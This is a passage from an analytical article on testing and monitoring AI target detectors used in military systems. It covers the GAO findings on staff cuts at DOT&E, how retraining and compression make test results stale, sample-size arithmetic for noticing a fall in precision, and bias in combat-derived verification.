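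| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* cites GAO briefing slides that give 126 positions before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The table omits two directorates that the office closed, which may explain the difference. One of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its closure may matter for AI detectors because test methods for them are still being developed.

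The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Not all of this drop of 92 reflects weaker oversight, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. For others, DOT&E decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, work on kinds of warfare outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reported that electronic warfare was one of the gaps. A reviewer without that background could easily accept a good average detection rate without asking how strong the jamming was. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

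The oversight list also omits most "middle tier" programmes, which follow a streamlined route for fielding equipment quickly. In February 2026 it included 15 of roughly 110. DOT&E staff feared that the armed services could use the middle-tier route to avoid some required tests. New detectors may well reach troops this way, so a buyer shouldn't assume that DOT&E has examined the evidence.

### The case for speed

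Hegseth said in his memorandum that DOT&E had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that troops also face danger while they wait for a new weapon. If an enemy changes its jamming every few months, a year of tests may show only that a detector works against jamming the enemy no longer uses.

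In its annual report, DOT&E supports more testing during development, when faults are cheaper to fix, and wants to greatly reduce or eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational tests. These changes could improve a detector if operators and testers help shape it early, but they could also weaken the evidence if the developer's own trials replace tests on withheld data.

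The critics' strongest objection is that cutting the number of independent testers may not speed up testing. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees called the cuts reckless and wrote that, as of May, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. They also cited an earlier GAO finding that the test policies covering most weapon spending largely failed to involve testers early. A larger test office could help fix that.

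According to the letter, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

GAO's evidence points to a risk but, as Military Times notes, the report does not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. GAO also relied heavily on the accounts of staff whose colleagues had lost their jobs, though its own figures on positions and programmes support their concern about workload. The argument for speed is most convincing when an army gives troops an imperfect detector and tells them where it fails, so they can work around the fault. GAO, however, warns about "undocumented" shortfalls, which troops would discover only in use.

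A proposal in the Senate's defence bill could change who does the testing. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command would probably understand its users well, but it might also have an interest in showing that its own systems work.

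### What makes a test result out of date

A test result applies to one software version under stated conditions, so it may no longer apply if either changes. The Air Force found this when its targeting program moved to a different sensor and viewing angle.

Compression is easier to overlook. Engineers often shrink a model to fit a drone's processor by storing its weights as less precise numbers, which slightly changes its scores. A tank that scored 0.62 may now score 0.59 and be missed if the threshold is 0.60. Testers should run the original and compressed versions on the same recordings. Suppose the original finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles and the compressed version finds 890. The detection rate falls by only one percentage point, but the compressed version could be missing 40 vehicles that the original found and finding 30 that the original missed. If most of those 40 are camouflaged, the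 compressed version may be much worse at the job the army needs it to do.

Retraining can make a model lose old skills. It can also produce a different model from the same data, as the Department of Defense acknowledges in Manual 5000.101, so a developer can't apply an old test result to the retrained model just by showing that the method stayed the same. A result can also become outdated while the detector stays the same, because the enemy may stop using the camouflage on which the detector was tested.

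| Change | Smallest sensible retest |
|---|---|
| New sensor or viewing angle | New independent trials with that sensor and angle |
| Compression | Both versions on the same recordings, with results for each class and a fresh check of the threshold |
| Retraining | Earlier test conditions, the new conditions and fresh withheld data |
| New enemy camouflage or jamming | Trials against the new method, with testers who try to improve on it |
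| Less human checking | A new assurance case for the new use |

These retests are suggestions, but the manual requires the programme manager to set the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. The test strategy must also include a monitoring plan and list the measures that testers must repeat for new sensors, data or threats. Test plans must state when and how often the developers train the model, and trace changes through versions of the data and software.

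The test organisations must enable "timely detection of data drift" and support ways of monitoring a fielded system. The manual's examples include automated alerts, disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or safer mode. It does not specify how much drift is too much or how quickly anyone must react, so each programme should set both limits in writing and name the person who can order a return to an earlier version or safer mode.

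Going back to an earlier version can cause other problems. Suppose version 3.2 learned to reject a new decoy but began to mistake farm trucks for armour. Returning to version 3.1 would correct the truck errors but bring back the decoy errors. If the drones have since received a new camera, version 3.1 may not work properly. The safer choice may be to keep version 3.2 to show operators where to look, but forbid using it to recommend targets.

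American guidance on software purchases may not help programme offices much with keeping a detector's evidence current. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took a hypothetical targeting system and ordinary flight-planning software through the same official planning steps. They judged the guidance on retraining triggers and drift to be weak or absent. Their list of principal documents omits Manual 5000.101, so the gap in the rules is smaller than their result suggests, but a programme office working from a similar list could miss the manual too.

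The hypothetical system also has to work where communications are poor, so some units might receive an update weeks after others. Every log needs to record the software version, or the monitors will average results from different versions as if they came from the same detector.

### Noticing a fall in precision

Suppose the detector had a precision of 95% in its tests, and the army wants to know if this falls to 85%. An analyst has to verify a random sample of alerts with information that did not come from the detector. The army accepts a 5% chance of a false warning and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall. With $p_0 = 0.95$ and $p_1 = 0.85$, the normal approximation gives

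$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 \approx 43.4$$

or 44 verified alerts after rounding up. The approximation is a little optimistic, because errors come in whole numbers. If five errors in 44 set off the warning, the chance of a false one is 6.7%. Requiring six lowers it to 2.2%, but then the chance of noticing the fall is only 66%. An exact calculation leads to 52 alerts with a warning at six errors, which meets both limits.

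If an analyst can verify two alerts a day, collecting 44 verified alerts takes 22 days. A detector that produces 40 alerts a day will have produced 880 by then. About 132 of those will be wrong if its precision has fallen to 85%, compared with 44 if it has stayed at 95%. Detecting a smaller fall, from 95% to 90%, would take about 150 verified alerts, or 75 days.

A collapse in precision is much easier to notice than a gradual decline. If precision fell to 25%, a rule that requires two errors in five alerts would trigger a warning 98% of the time. Monitors can reasonably use both a rule based on few alerts for collapses and one based on more alerts for gradual decline, though each extra rule adds false warnings. Even the 52-alert rule alone would have about a 47% chance of at least one false warning in a year of 14 batches. A warning should therefore usually lead to an immediate check, with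 tighter restrictions until the check is complete.

Precision can also fall when the detector works as well as before. If the enemy withdraws 70% of its vehicles and civilian traffic stays the same, a precision of 95% would drop to 85% because there are fewer real targets. Retraining would not solve this, but the operators would still need to know that a larger share of their alerts were now wrong.

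Monitoring the input data gives faster warnings because nobody has to verify anything first. Software can detect that the images have become darker or that the drone is flying higher. But it may warn about harmless changes and miss a new decoy that looks like the vehicles in the training data, so it should supplement the verified sample.

### Why combat rarely supplies the right answers

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, plans to collect data from the operational use of early versions, and wants developers to build diagnostics into their software. The Pentagon went further in an October 2026 letter about autonomous systems, writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat has real enemies and real weather, which no test range can fully reproduce,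 but people can seldom tell afterwards which of the detector's answers were right.

Troops cannot verify every strike, and the ones they can verify are not a random sample. Let $v_c$ be the chance that someone verifies a correct alert and $v_w$ the chance for a wrong one. The precision among verified alerts is then

$$\frac{p\,v_c}{p\,v_c+(1-p)\,v_w}$$

where $p$ is the true precision. Suppose $p$ is 85%. A burning tank is easy to confirm from the air, so analysts verify half of the correct alerts, but only a tenth of the wrong ones. The detector then appears to have a precision of 97%. If investigators instead look mainly at complaints about civilian harm, and the two chances swap places, it appears to have a precision of 53%.

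The remedy is to choose alerts for verification at random as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcome. Some will still be impossible to verify. If analysts draw 44 alerts, confirm 28, find two wrong and can't settle the other 14, the precision in the sample is between 64% and 95%. Counting only the 30 settled alerts would give 93% and hide most of the uncertainty.

Missed targets are harder to count because they produce no alert. In the earlier scene with 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, the detector missed half a launcher on average. An analyst who checked 1,000 of the unreported objects at random would have about a 5% chance of finding a missed launcher. A second sensor gives a better estimate. If it finds 40 launchers and the detector had reported 26 of them, the estimated detection rate is 65%. But both sensors may miss a launcher under a good camouflage net, so the real rate is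 probably lower.

A large number of strikes reveals little about a detector's accuracy. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports that in the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System while striking thousands of targets within days. This is evidence of speed, but detection rate and precision can't be calculated without a count of wrong identifications. RUSI also says tools in the system can help with post-strike assessment. If the same software or data is used to choose a target and then to judge the strike, the assessment may repeat the original mistake.

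RUSI says a US strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians and appears to have resulted from faulty historical data. NDTV reports an estimate of 120 children killed and a Pentagon investigation. The school stood beside an Iranian naval base. RUSI considers it almost certain that AI tools helped prepare the strike, but blames the people responsible for checking the intelligence. Neither account shows that a detector misidentified the building.

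The case is still a warning for anyone who scores detectors with combat data. If an old record wrongly lists a school as part of a base, an analyst who uses that record as ground truth will count a strike on the school as a correct identification. To catch the error, the analyst would need current information from another source, such as recent images of children entering the building.
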